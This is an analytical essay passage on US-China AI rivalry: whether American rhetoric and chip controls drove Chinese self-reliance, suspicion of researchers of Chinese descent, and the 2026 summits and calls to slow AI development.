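*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used Google's Gemini model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each country described the other. American descriptions of China became lastingly adversarial in March 2018, and Chinese descriptions of the United States did so in May 2019. This order is consistent with China responding to American language, but China may have been responding to American policy. Trump ordered tariffs on Chinese goods in March 2018, and in May 2019 he raised tariffs and restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. China might have responded the same way to these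 measures however Washington had described them. The documents also concern the whole relationship, not just AI.

Scholars disagree about whether words or power drive American policy toward China. Realists in international relations think the United States turned against China because China was catching up, and any leading power would have done the same. Ducci and Lee argue that changes in the dominant stories Americans told about China shaped the American side of the "tech war". Both could be partly right, since a rising rival makes some stories easier to believe.

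Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. By Sacks's first-hand account, a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening words about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes how American language could weaken restraint in China.

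Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described a similar pressure in September 2026. Liu specialises in kernels, the small programs that make chips run efficiently, and expects AI to write them as well as he does within a year. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he writes that if he stopped working, other companies' models would still end his career, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". However, he is describing a race between companies, which would exist even without Washington's talk about China.

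Export controls have changed what Chinese companies do. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who adjusted by using permitted chips, training models that needed less compute and improving their software. Foreign Affairs describes the wider exchange of controls and retaliation as a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China might look for leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait.

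But efficient models are not the response the prophecy predicts. If China had been provoked into a race to AGI, it would probably have pooled its computing power in one large project and stopped publishing its best models. It has done neither. Some of its drive for self-reliance also began before the American controls. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and acknowledged its weakness in high-end chips in its 2017 AI plan.

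The best test of whether American restrictions drive China's pursuit of self-reliance is how Beijing responds when Washington relaxes them. When Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. If the restrictions had been the only cause of that pursuit, Beijing should have welcomed the chips. China may always have wanted its own chip industry, or years of controls may have convinced its leaders that they could never again depend on American suppliers. In the second case, the pursuit of self-reliance would be harder to reverse than to start. Internal Chinese documents that gave American statements as the reason for a decision would help settle the question, but outsiders rarely see them.

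The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the mechanism. American controls gave China more reason to build its own chips and weakened the position of Chinese advocates of caution. They haven't yet produced the race to superintelligence that many Americans feared, though Rendall and his co-authors think China may still feel compelled to join one.

### Suspicion of people of Chinese descent

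Talk of an arms race can also affect people who have no part in it. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (Big Data & Society, 2024), McInerney uses Asian American and Asian diaspora studies to argue that this talk has a racial side, which most of its critics have neglected. The talk builds on the idea of a "clash of civilizations" between East and West, a phrase the political scientist Samuel Huntington made famous in the 1990s. McInerney regards the clash as a myth that presents China and the United States as separate and opposed worlds, and connects such language to the profiling of Asian Americans.

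Executives often describe the contest as a clash of civilisations. In February 2025 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Describing two civilisations as at war makes anyone who belongs to both look like a possible traitor. Yet a large share of the researchers in American AI laboratories were born in China, and the American lead depends partly on them.

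Such suspicion can lead to criminal charges, as it did under the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. The initiative was meant to stop economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged scientists with failing to disclose Chinese connections. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. The government dropped its case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, a year after arresting him.

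This was not a consequence of the race to AGI, because the programme covered many technologies and began four years before ChatGPT. China has also stolen American technology, so not every investigation was prejudiced. McInerney's article interprets language and doesn't measure how much profiling the arms-race talk causes. Measuring that would require separating the effect of talk about AI from the effects of the trade war, real espionage cases and the Covid pandemic, all of which affected how Americans saw China. But the language could still make profiling worse even if AI isn't the main cause, and driving researchers away would damage the lead that the language is meant to protect.

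### The 2026 summits and the calls to slow down

The race frame seemed for a while to make it difficult for the United States and China to discuss AI safety, but it does not completely control policy. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists. The head of American Edge, a group funded by Meta, said that politicians like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead.

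In September Anthropic warned about the dangers of AI, and *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) described "a frenzy of headlines about AI safety". Trump played down calls for a slowdown and declared, in capital letters, that "whoever wins AI, wins". He received Xi in Washington less than two weeks later. The two agreed on the channel for handling AI incidents and, in Shenzhen in November, on "minimum guardrails".

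These agreements show that leaders who talk about a race can still cooperate, but not that the race is over. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, but they kept building missiles for decades. An incident channel similarly reduces the danger of misunderstanding without slowing the United States or China. A stronger sign of change would be an agreement that slowed both countries somewhat, such as a limit on training runs that inspectors could check.

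Trump's government also renamed the technology. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but left the legal definition alone, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). A program that sorts tax forms can therefore count as superintelligence. This makes it easy to confuse a lead in superintelligence as Bostrom used the word, which might let a country dominate the world, with a lead in what the White House now calls superintelligence, which could just mean better office software. Because the order changed almost nothing but the word, it offers a rare chance to test whether words alone affect policy. Researchers could check whether members of Congress become more willing to vote for spending or controls when a bill uses the new term, though two months is too short to tell.

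On the day of the order, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump. In December the White House said six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. The administration had promised to win by removing rules, and asking for audits conflicts with that approach, though less directly than a law would because the commitments are voluntary.

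Some people in China suspect that American calls to slow down are another form of containment. The suspicion is understandable, because if both countries stop where they are, the one that is ahead stays ahead, and Anthropic, which warns most loudly about the dangers, also wants to keep advanced chips out of China. In a post that spread widely in China, Liu Shengyu writes that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to offer the best AI to everyone cheaply, and that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. There is a similar concern in London, where Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises people to heed Anthropic's warning, but not to accept it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

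The charge of containment fits some proposals better than others. It fits Aschenbrenner's plan best, because the United States would make sure of winning before offering China terms. If only American companies slowed down, China would catch up, which is the opposite of containment. An equal pause would preserve the American lead for as long as it lasted. The chip controls complicate such a pause further, since China would give up time it could use to build its own chip industry while the United States kept all its restrictions. American negotiators could answer the suspicion by offering to relax some of the controls in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, and by opening American ones to the same inspectors.
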